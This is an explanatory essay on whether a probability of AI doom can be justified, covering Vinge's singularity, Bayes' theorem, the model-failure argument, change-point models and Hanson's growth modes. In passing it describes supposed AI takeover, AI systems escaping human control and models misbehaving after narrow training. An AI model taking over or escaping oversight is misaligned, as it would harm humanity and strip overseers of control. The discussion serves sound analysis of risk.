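# Bayesian forecasting beyond a technological singularity

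## The singularity, Bayesian probability and P(doom)

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in 1993 and thought existing models of the future would fail at that point. Many people who take the idea seriously nevertheless put a number on P(doom), their degree of belief that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Whether anyone can sensibly hold such a number depends a good deal on what "singularity", "probability" and "doom" mean, and people use each word in more than one way.

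### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), who was von Neumann's friend. Ulam mentioned a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. His sentence does not mention thinking machines. It is his summary of the conversation, not a quotation from von Neumann, and he does not record which of them used the word.

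In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the Bayesian statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same again, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He wrongly thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. He was more careful about what would follow. He expected his own theory of the brain to explain part of the first machine's behaviour, but ultraintelligent machines would design all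 the later ones, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vinge first used the idea in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* (Vinge, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*). The text that people cite is his 1993 talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. It lists four routes to intelligence beyond the human: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, interfaces that merge people with machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge then argued by analogy that natural selection has to try out its solutions in the world, whereas humans can imagine what would happen and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would open a regime (a period in which the process that produces events keeps the same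 structure) as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

Vinge called the start of that regime the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". An edited version of the essay, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, has "our old models", which leaves more room for new ones. Vinge used the essay's other famous image, the "opaque wall across the future", to describe what had happened to writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in specific stories what technology may do. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. The image therefore describes something narrower than a limit on all knowledge.

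Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. If it was not coming at all, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. He had "only analogies" for the weeks after the event, but he still named physical extinction as one possibility, suggested that there might be worse ones, and imagined a golden age with something close to immortality. He attached no probability to any of these outcomes. He thought the best guesses about that world would come from considering "strong superhumanity", meaning minds that differ from human ones in kind and not just in speed.

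### Three meanings of "singularity"

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several theses. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil, John Smart) | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict with fair precision when AI and other inventions will arrive. |
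| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, the source of all progress so far, and the future will then differ in kind from the present. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology. Technology that raises intelligence closes the loop, and smarter minds make still smarter ones. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it. |

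Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the creation of smarter-than-human AI. Such a forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which holds that nobody can predict what smarter-than-human minds will do. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, which holds that progress would outpace Moore's law. These two strong claims contradict each other as well, because the explosion claim predicts what happens after machines pass the human level. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, which the discussion site LessWrong gives as 2045, belongs to the first school and has little to do with the idea that the future beyond the Singularity is unpredictable.

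Yudkowsky illustrated the event-horizon view with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A person would have to play at its level to know where it would move, though a much weaker player could still predict that it would win. He credited the view to Vinge, but Vinge's 1993 essay is less absolute than the strong claim. It recommends a method for making the best guesses about the post-Singularity world, which implies that some guesses are better than others. Here, "Singularity" means the point at which intelligence greater than human drives progress, a sense common to Vinge's definition and the core claims of the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools. This definition leaves open how fast that progress would be and how far anyone could foresee it.

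### Whether an intelligence explosion has begun

Researchers can now look for Good's feedback loop in the records of AI companies. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and others published GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which defines an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. Based on preliminary evidence, they treat such an explosion as possible, not as already under way.

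The most direct evidence since then is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it called this figure uncertain, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* includes METR's main qualification, that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important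 stages of training. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Two years of progress in one year is a marked acceleration, but it falls short of years of progress in months. The disagreement is about whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that researchers must already have sped up far more than progress has. AI capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, and in a simple model that weights labour and experiments equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Because each discovery is harder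 than the last, she settled on about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally. A naive extrapolation, in her words, then gives superintelligence within a year. Her figure of ten depends heavily on the simple model. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text.

Other researchers doubt that the loop will run away. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, some months before METR's findings came out. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the same split between observers who see the early stages of Good's loop and others who find AI tools in research about as mundane as spreadsheets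 were when they replaced paper. Late in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, declared that "Superintelligence is arriving". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* contrasted his remark with the fact that no AI system has yet developed its own successor without people. The Singularity in Vinge's sense has therefore not happened, and every current P(doom) is a forecast made before it.

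### Credences and how evidence changes them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.2 thinks no rain is four times as likely as rain. The credences for rain and no rain must add up to 1. More generally, a forecaster divides a total credence of 1 among a set of possibilities that do not overlap and leave nothing out. This set is called the hypothesis space.

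The conditional probability P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", is the probability that A is true, assuming B is true. It is the share of B's probability that falls on cases where A is also true. P(A | B) can differ greatly from P(B | A). For example, very few people who go near water drown, even though nearly everyone who drowns has been near water.

Bayesian forecasting uses conditional probabilities to revise beliefs. The credence in a hypothesis H before some piece of evidence E comes in is the prior, P(H). The probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true is the likelihood, P(E | H). The credence afterwards is the posterior, P(H | E), and Bayes' theorem gives it:

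P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose a doctor thinks, before any test, that a patient has an illness with probability 0.2. The test comes out positive in 90 per cent of people who have the illness and in 30 per cent of those who do not. Out of 1,000 such patients, 200 would be ill, and 180 of them would test positive. Of the 800 healthy ones, 240 would test positive as well. That makes 420 positive results, of which 180 belong to ill patients, so a positive result should move the doctor from 0.2 to 180/420, or about 0.43. In the terms of the theorem:

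0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The test result made the illness more likely, but it is still less likely than not. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result favours the illness, and here it is 0.9 divided by 0.3, which is 3. Multiplying the doctor's initial odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is again a probability of 0.43.

A second doctor who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.75 on the same result, so one test leaves the two doctors about as far apart as they were. Five positive results would take them to roughly 0.98 and above 0.99, if the results are independent given the patient's true state. Bayesians usually answer the worry that priors are arbitrary by pointing out that enough evidence swamps them. This works only when there is evidence of the right kind and the doctors know the likelihoods. Bayes' theorem supplies neither the likelihoods nor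 the prior. The likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.3 come from experience with other patients, and ideally the prior of 0.2 does too.

### Frequencies, degrees of belief and Knight's uncertainty

The figures for the test are frequencies, and on one account of probability, all probabilities are frequencies. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of P(doom), gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. A probability of this kind needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a base rate.

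On the Bayesian account, a probability is a credence, or degree of belief, and a person can have one about an event that happens only once. For example, someone can give a 50 per cent chance that a meeting will waste their time without consulting a record of past meetings. Every P(doom) is a probability in this sense, as Cosmos Institute points out, though a television viewer who hears the number may well take it for a measured rate. The essay also claims that the Bayesian framework requires only that credences be consistent, which is true of its most permissive form. Many Bayesians also require credences to match known frequencies where there are any, but there are none for human extinction by AI, so this requirement does not constrain P(doom).

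In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they understand the situation too poorly to do so. Bayesians answer that a person can always state a degree of belief, so probability applies to every situation. Knight's distinction still matters when deciding how much to rely on such a probability.

### What P(doom) refers to

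The term P(doom) began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning and the dangers of AI. According to the Cosmos Institute, it reached the news in 2023 after researchers signed an open letter about the threat from AI development. Published estimates range from 0 to nearly 100 per cent, partly because people are answering different questions.

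Estimates of P(doom) differ first in the event they refer to. The narrowest reading is extinction, the death of every human being. Disempowerment is wider: people survive but permanently lose control over their future to AI systems. GovAI's summary uses this meaning when it warns of superintelligent systems that irreversibly escape human control and marginalise humanity. The permanent loss of humanity's potential is wider still. It includes any outcome that forever closes off most of the good that people might have achieved, such as a lasting dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power. Vinge would have needed one of the wider readings, since he thought that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility.

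The deadline in a forecast can matter as much as the event. "By 2030", "this century" and "ever" make three different propositions, and a credence can only stay the same or rise as the deadline gets later. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported in November 2026 that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months. That claim is about takeover in a specific period, so it does not establish what Christiano thinks about extinction or about the rest of the century.

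Then there is the condition. Some people give the probability of catastrophe on the supposition that somebody builds advanced AI, and others give it outright, so that their number also covers the chance that nobody does. The two connect by multiplication, because an advanced AI that nobody builds can harm no one:

P(doom) = P(doom | advanced AI) × P(advanced AI)

The same beliefs can produce a P(doom) from 4 to 25 per cent, depending on which outcomes count, the time horizon and whether the estimate assumes advanced AI. A hypothetical forecaster thinks it 80 per cent likely that somebody builds advanced AI this century. If they do, she gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction before 2100 and another 15 per cent chance that people survive but permanently lose control. Given advanced AI, her P(doom) is therefore 10 per cent if only extinction counts and 25 per cent if permanent loss of control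 counts too. Without that condition, the figures are 8 and 20 per cent. If she puts the chance of advanced AI by 2040 at 40 per cent and expects any catastrophe to follow at once, her figures for 2040 are 4 and 10 per cent.

"Advanced AI" is a broader condition than "a Singularity". GovAI's list of dangers includes AI-enabled pandemics and cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and people could cause either using systems that don't drive progress themselves. A bad enough disaster of this kind would count as doom even if nothing smarter than a human had taken over research. A Singularity could also go well, as in the golden age that Vinge imagined. A P(doom) therefore combines the risk of catastrophe before and after a Singularity, and a forecaster who thinks the period after it is unknowable may still be able to estimate the risk before it.

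## The argument that no probability can be given

Some critics hold that nobody can justify a P(doom), because the number depends on a period that present models do not describe. Their case, called the model-failure argument here, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A justified probability forecast needs a model that links present evidence to the outcome.
2. A Singularity is a point past which present models fail.
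3. P(doom) concerns outcomes past that point.
4. Therefore no P(doom) is justified.

People usually state parts of this argument and leave the rest implicit. Cosmos Institute defends something close to premise 1 by comparing AI with COVID. Early in the pandemic, researchers had data on hospitalisation and the severity of cases. They used epidemiological models to estimate from these data how many infected people would die, then tested the models against the actual number of deaths. AI researchers also have small findings, such as that training an AI model on a narrow task can make it misbehave more widely. But according to Cosmos Institute, they have no model for turning such findings into a probability of extinction.

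Premise 2 is common even among people who build AI. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026), "I don't think we can really predict what a future state looks like". In the same article she called the odds of human extinction "not zero", so she evidently did not think unpredictability rules out every statement about the odds.

In this argument, a model is any account of how things work, with or without equations, that makes some outcomes more probable than others given the evidence. The conclusion follows only if two doubtful conditions hold: premise 2 covers every model that could supply the link in premise 1, and premise 3 covers everything that counts as doom.

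### Meaningless, unjustified or useless

Critics of P(doom) draw at least three different conclusions, often in the same essay: that the number is meaningless, that no single value is justified, and that the number is useless for decisions.

The claim that such a probability is meaningless is the hardest to defend. In *Not Even Wrong*, Cosmos Institute asks what outcome would show that a P(doom) of 30 per cent was wrong. No outcome would, but the same is true of a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. People trust weather forecasters because they can compare hundreds of forecasts with the weather that followed. Nobody can do this for P(doom), which is a good reason to distrust the number but doesn't make it meaningless. The
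 claim that every human being will be dead by 2100 is either true or false, and a person can compare her confidence in it with her confidence that she will draw a red ball from an urn whose contents she knows. Cosmos Institute's own objection to the P(doom) of zero that it attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen makes sense only if the number means something. It objects that nobody can rule out an event whose conditions nobody has tested.

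The claim that no single value is justified means that the evidence does not favour 15 per cent over, for example, 5 or 40. The evidence could still rule out some values. The model-failure argument could establish at most this claim, since its premises are about what justifies a forecast.

Whether a number is useful depends on the decision as well as the evidence. If a government would act the same way at every value from 5 to 40 per cent, it does not need to know which value is right. Even a well-justified number is useless if no available choice depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, limit their conclusion to public policy and allow that forecasts may help companies. Cosmos Institute, by contrast, infers from the wide spread of estimates, and the lack of any way to settle the dispute, that such a figure is about as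 useful as no number at all. To support that conclusion, it would need to show which decisions depend on the exact value.

### Which models fail

Vinge's own version of premise 2 is weaker than the argument requires. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, for which thirteen people wrote comments. In his replies, Vinge noted that they objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He explained that he had chosen "singularity" as a metaphor from general relativity, for a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description.

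Suppose, for example, that a quantity has grown as 1 ÷ (2030 − t), where t is the year. The formula gives 0.1 for 2020 and 1 for 2029. For 2030 it requires division by zero, and for 2031 it gives −1, which is impossible if the quantity is a number of computers. The formula therefore cannot describe the quantity from 2030 onward, but this does not show that nobody could find a better formula beforehand.

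Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, took this to mean that Vinge did not literally believe the future would be unknowable. Vinge's intuition still favoured that stronger claim, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds in a general way, if slowly. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible. "Less understandable" is a matter of degree, so it gives a forecaster reason to trust her models less but doesn't establish how much less.

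Some models would almost certainly still hold, including the conservation of energy and the ban on signalling faster than light. Vinge accepted that the physicist Michael Nielsen, one of the commentators, had given good examples of clear goals that would remain impossible. Computers would still need energy and materials. Economics might still apply if many agents of similar power competed for scarce resources.

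It is less clear that any of these models helps with P(doom). A forecaster knows from biology and physics that humans die without food, oxygen and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, but physical law doesn't determine whether machines will take these things away. Economics predicts that agents will trade when both sides gain, but it does not follow that humans would have anything a superhuman agent wanted to buy. A defender of the argument can therefore drop the claim that all models fail and claim only that no surviving model links present evidence to humanity's survival. This narrower premise is more plausible and is enough for the argument.

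Coarse predictions might still fill the gap. In a discussion on the Extropians e-mail list after the symposium (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney examined the popular analogy that superhumans would be to humans as humans are to insects. Insects understand nothing about human society, but butterflies instinctively avoid large animals, which helps them escape people with nets. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour. The example is less comforting than he suggested, because a butterfly's instincts don't warn it about pesticides or a developer who wants to build on its meadow. An observer can predict some of a more intelligent agent's actions but miss the ones that determine whether the observer survives.

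Defining a Singularity as the point where all models fail makes premise 2 true automatically, but it leaves open whether building superhuman AI would bring about a Singularity in that sense. In the same way, defining a "ghost storm" as a storm that no meteorologist can track does not show whether the next hurricane will be one. If a Singularity requires only that greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, superhuman AI that took over research would clearly bring one about, but the failure of models would need a separate argument. The model-failure argument looks stronger than it is if a reader uses the first definition for premise 2 and the second for premise 3. Yudkowsky complained that many accounts of the Singularity lacked separate premises and conclusions, and wrote that a thesis needs an internal structure of argument, "not just a definition".

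Vinge's definition did not stop him from forecasting. His 1993 essay gave a range of dates for the event and listed extinction among the possible outcomes. In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), he ranked scenarios from most to least probable, though he called it "really foolish" to bet. The first was a very sudden takeoff from finely distributed computing systems. The second was no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of large software. Below these were two gentler routes, in which technology amplifies human intelligence or merges people and machines into a kind of collective organism. The ranking has no numbers, but it expresses comparative degrees of belief. However, it is mostly about whether and how a Singularity would arrive, and Vinge said the form of the world afterwards was "not at all specified or restricted".

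### Arrival and aftermath

That difference matters for premise 3. The events that lead to a Singularity happen before it, while humans still drive progress. The failure of models after the Singularity therefore does not prevent forecasts of its arrival, though such forecasts may be poor for other reasons.

Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, splits the arrival into three events. A is the building of computers with at least human intelligence within 100 years. B is those computers rapidly and repeatedly improving themselves until they far exceed humans. C is an enormous transformation of the world, which he identifies with the Singularity. He assumes that C requires B and that B requires A, so the probabilities multiply:

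P(C) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) × P(A)

Nielsen asks which values a reasonable person could hold, given how little anyone understands about intelligence, rather than arguing for exact ones. He thinks a person would need deep insight into how human thought differs from computation to put P(A) at 0.01. Putting it at 0.99 would require being sure that no unknown obstacle stands in the way and that civilisation will not suffer a major setback within a century. He therefore allows 0.1 to 0.9 for P(A), the same for P(B | A), and 0.2 to 0.9 for P(C | B), so the product ranges from 0.002 to about 0.73. His narrower ranges for a "moderate person" are 0.2 to 0.8 for each of P(A) and P(B | A), and 0.3 to 0.8 for P(C | B), which give a product of roughly 0.01 to 0.5.

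The weak point in Nielsen's method is how the ranges are chosen. A reader of his post proposed adding a step between B and C, that the new intelligences care about the physical world at all. Nielsen replied that an extra step changes nothing, because P(C | B) is the product of the probabilities of the two smaller steps. He is right about the algebra, but the reader answered that someone applying his method would give each of the two steps a range of 0.2 to 0.9. P(C | B) would then run from 0.04 to 0.81, and the lowest figure for P(C) would fall from 0.002 to 0.0004. This is a good objection, because although the equation keeps a forecaster's numbers consistent with one another, if she chooses each range out of general caution, her answer depends on how many steps she divides the story into.

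Nielsen's chain also leaves out routes that Vinge included, such as the biological improvement of human brains, so it covers only a Singularity reached through computers. If a Singularity begins when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it begins at about step B, and P(C | B) is then a prediction about what happens afterwards. This prediction, that the world will change enormously, is very coarse, but many people who call the aftermath unknowable make it with confidence. The chain does not estimate whether the change would be good or bad for humanity.

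Some catastrophes might happen before the singularity. Vinge imagined two states with military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently. They spy on each other, the race speeds up, and in the last hours both sides take very big risks. "That might be a real extinction event", he wrote. Human officials under pressure make the fatal decisions in this scenario, and historians and political scientists have models of how such people behave.

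Other cases may be only partly predictable with present models. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence comes from the power it would confer and from making dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not any AI escapes human control. A person who used a superhuman system to make a weapon would have familiar human motives, so present models might give some idea of how many people would want to do so. But they might not help predict what the weapon would be or whether anyone could defend against it.

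The word "point" also suggests a sharper boundary than there may be. The research organisation Forethought, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separates three feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. Training a new model takes the least time and building new chip factories takes the most. If an explosion depended on new factories, construction times would still limit it after AI had taken over software research, so a forecaster could still use them. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also describes the Singularity as a process. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he had called a social network for AI agents "the very early stages of the singularity". In a later interview he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that autonomous systems and robots would annihilate humanity, according to Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid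 headlong race for AI*. A social network of bots is poor evidence that a Singularity has begun, but if a Singularity can have early stages, different forecasting models could fail at different times.

Premise 3 is therefore true of only part of P(doom).

### How far the unknown part reaches

Let S be a Singularity this century and D be doom this century. A catastrophe that strikes first and prevents the Singularity counts as doom without S. P(doom) then has two parts:

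P(D) = P(D | S) × P(S) + P(D | not S) × P(not S)

Suppose a forecaster gives S a probability of 0.3 and doom a probability of 0.02 if S does not happen. She claims to know nothing about P(D | S), so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The case without a Singularity contributes 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 to her P(doom). The case with one contributes 0.3 × P(D | S), which is between 0 and 0.3. Her P(doom) therefore lies between 0.014 and 0.314.

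Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the evidence limits a quantity to a range but doesn't determine its value. The width of the range always equals P(S), so complete ignorance about the aftermath leaves a wider range the more probable a Singularity is. The table uses a fixed chance of 0.02 for doom without a Singularity.

| P(S) | Lowest P(doom) | Highest P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
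| 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.069 |
| 0.3 | 0.014 | 0.314 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.902 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lower limit on P(doom) falls as a Singularity becomes more probable, because it assumes that the Singularity goes perfectly, and a more probable Singularity leaves a smaller chance of doom without one. Someone who is certain that a Singularity will come this century, but knows nothing about what follows, has no information about P(doom), so for her the model-failure argument succeeds completely. A forecaster who is also uncertain about P(S) can include that uncertainty in her estimate of P(doom). With Nielsen's moderate range of 1 to 50 per cent for P(S), her P(doom) would lie between 1 and 51 per cent.

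The example supports much of the critics' case against P(doom). Nothing in it favours 0.05 over 0.25. The midpoint, 0.164, is no better justified, since choosing it means claiming that P(D | S) is 0.5, and the forecaster has said that she has no grounds for any such claim. If she nevertheless announces a P(doom) of 0.15, that implies a P(D | S) of about 0.45, and a critic can fairly ask where the 0.45 came from. The critic can also challenge the 0.3 and the 0.02, since the range depends on them.

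The limits also help defenders of P(doom). If the inputs are sound, the forecaster has good reason to reject both 0 and 0.5, so some numbers are better than others. Very high estimates require a high probability of a Singularity. Cosmos Institute puts Yudkowsky's P(doom) at roughly 95 to 100 per cent. Anyone who holds 95 per cent for this century and accepts the 0.02 must think a Singularity at least 94.9 per cent likely, even on the assumption that it would certainly kill everyone. People can argue about that figure using models of the present world. A range of 0.014 to 0.314 is enough for any decision that depends only on whether the risk exceeds 1 per cent, but not for one that depends on whether it exceeds 10 per cent. Some philosophers would let the forecaster keep the whole range as her state of belief, while most Bayesians would tell her to find a prior for P(D | S) and calculate a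 single number.

Whether she can do so depends on why P(D | S) is supposed to be unknown, and people who call the aftermath unpredictable have at least three reasons in mind. The first is that past data about progress come from a world in which human researchers did the work, and the patterns in those data may not continue once that changes. The second is that smarter agents would be making the decisions, and a forecaster may be unable to work out what they would choose. The third is that the future may depend on knowledge that nobody has yet and on possibilities that nobody has listed. Each can occur without the others, so a reply to one may not answer the other two. For example, human-level minds running at a million times human speed would transform research without being wiser than people, and new discoveries don't require superhuman agents, since human physicists discovered nuclear fission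 in 1938.

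## Whether a forecast needs the process to stay the same

The worry that data from human research will stop being a guide assumes that a forecast needs a stable process. But a quantity can change a great deal while the rule behind it stays constant, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. Bayesians also have methods for when the rule itself changes.

### Learning from a process that stays the same

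Statisticians call a sequence of events exchangeable for a forecaster if she gives the same outcomes the same probability in any order. This is the kind of stability that lets people learn from frequencies. Suppose an inspector tests light bulbs from a production line. The bulbs are exchangeable for her if she thinks "fault, pass, pass" is as probable as "pass, pass, fault", and if reordering the results never changes their probability, however many bulbs she tests.

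In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what follows from this assumption. If an endless sequence of pass-or-fail events is exchangeable, the forecaster's credences are the same as if every event had one constant but unknown probability, θ, and she had a prior over the possible values of θ. Her probability for a particular sequence of n tests with k faults is then

P(sequence) = the average of θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k) over her prior for θ

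This is why she can use past frequencies to forecast. Suppose she gives equal credence to a fault rate of 1 per cent and one of 10 per cent, and then 50 bulbs in a row pass. The chance of that is about 0.605 at the lower rate and 0.005 at the higher one, so her credence in the lower rate rises from 0.5 to about 0.99. Her probability that the next bulb is faulty falls from 0.055 to 0.011. This forecast needs the fifty-first bulb to come from the same process as the first fifty, though she doesn't need to know why bulbs fail. If the factory changes its supplier overnight, the order of the tests matters, so exchangeability fails.

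Stationarity is a weaker assumption than exchangeability, and it is often enough for forecasting. A process is stationary if the probability of any pattern does not depend on when the pattern starts. Wet days tend to follow wet days, so a wet week followed by a dry week is more probable than two weeks of alternating wet and dry days. The days are therefore not exchangeable. But if the chance of each pattern, adjusted for the season, does not drift over the years, a forecaster can still use old weather records to estimate how often it will rain.

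A Singularity would probably break both assumptions for any record of human research. A forecaster who simply extended the record past that point would make the same mistake as the inspector did after the supplier changed.

### Forecasting across a change

She can instead put the change into her model. In a change-point model, data come from a series of regimes, and the rule that produces them changes abruptly from one regime to the next. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave a simple way to forecast with such a model as data arrive. Within a regime, the data follow one probability distribution with constant parameters, such as an average and a spread. When a regime ends, the model draws new parameters from a prior, independently of the old ones.

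Since nobody announces the changes, the method keeps a credence for every possible "run length", the time since the last change. With each observation, a run either grows by one step or ends and drops to zero. The chance that it ends is called the hazard. If regimes last λ steps on average and an old regime is no more likely to end than a young one, the hazard is 1/λ at every step. Bayes' theorem then shifts credence towards the run lengths that best predicted the new observation. The forecast averages over all of them:

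P(next observation) = the sum over r of P(next observation | the last r observations) × P(run length r | all data)

Adams and MacKay tried this on 4,050 magnetic readings from the drilling of a well, with an average regime of 250 readings. The breaks the method found closely matched abrupt shifts in the readings, which reflect the layers of rock. Just after each break, the forecasts became less precise because the model had little data from the new layer and relied on its prior.

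A Bayesian forecast therefore doesn't need the process to stay the same. This model does assume that the process always changes in the same way, with the same hazard and the same prior over new regimes, which makes the regimes exchangeable even though the observations are not. That assumption is reasonable for a drill that passes through many layers of rock.

Suppose that a regime has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year. The chance that it survives for 20 years is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so at least one change has probably occurred by then (64 per cent). The forecast for an event in the twentieth year is

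P(event) = 0.36 × P(event | old regime) + 0.64 × P(event | new regime)

where the last term is an average over the prior for new regimes. The formula also covers several changes in a row, since the latest regime always comes from the same prior.

If centuries of data put the event's yearly probability at 1 per cent under the old regime, the old regime contributes only 0.36 percentage points to the forecast. The forecast is 1.6 per cent if the prior gives the event an average probability of 2 per cent under new regimes, and 32 per cent if the prior gives it 50 per cent. Another thousand years of data from the old regime would hardly narrow the gap between these forecasts. The old regime still has more than half of the weight after 13 years, but less than 8 per cent after 50 years.

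A forecaster can learn the prior over new regimes and the 5 per cent figure from data only if she has seen earlier changes. Otherwise she must choose the prior on other grounds, such as symmetry or expert judgement. The change-point model does link present evidence to an outcome past the change, as required, but how useful that link is depends on how many earlier changes resemble the next one.

### Growth modes as a sample of earlier changes

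Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to learn from such changes in economic history. He treated the past two million years as a series of "growth modes", each with its own constant growth rate in world product, the value of everything people produce. In a draft from May 2000, he fitted three modes to 54 estimates of world product and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

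| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 550 million BC | 34 million years | not known |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If the next change speeds up growth by one of these three factors, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But a small change in the model makes the estimate much less precise. A simple sum of four modes fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. It splits the industrial revolution into two smaller changes, and the next doubling time could then be anything from 18 days to four years. An economy that doubled every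 four years would astonish economists but still be recognisable to them, while one that doubled every two weeks is much harder to imagine.

The timing is even less certain. In the three-mode model, if the industrial mode lasts for as much growth as either of the two earlier modes did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when Hanson wrote. The comparison with brain size gives 2072, and a different way of measuring growth within a mode gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

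Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The sum of four modes gave a 35-fold increase in world product over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred three-mode model gave only 22-fold. This is a fair test of forecasts within a regime, but industry was well under way by 1900, so it does not show that anyone could have foreseen industry from the record of hunting and farming. Growth since 2000 has not fit the three-mode model well either. By its formula, the economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020, but world product took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020).

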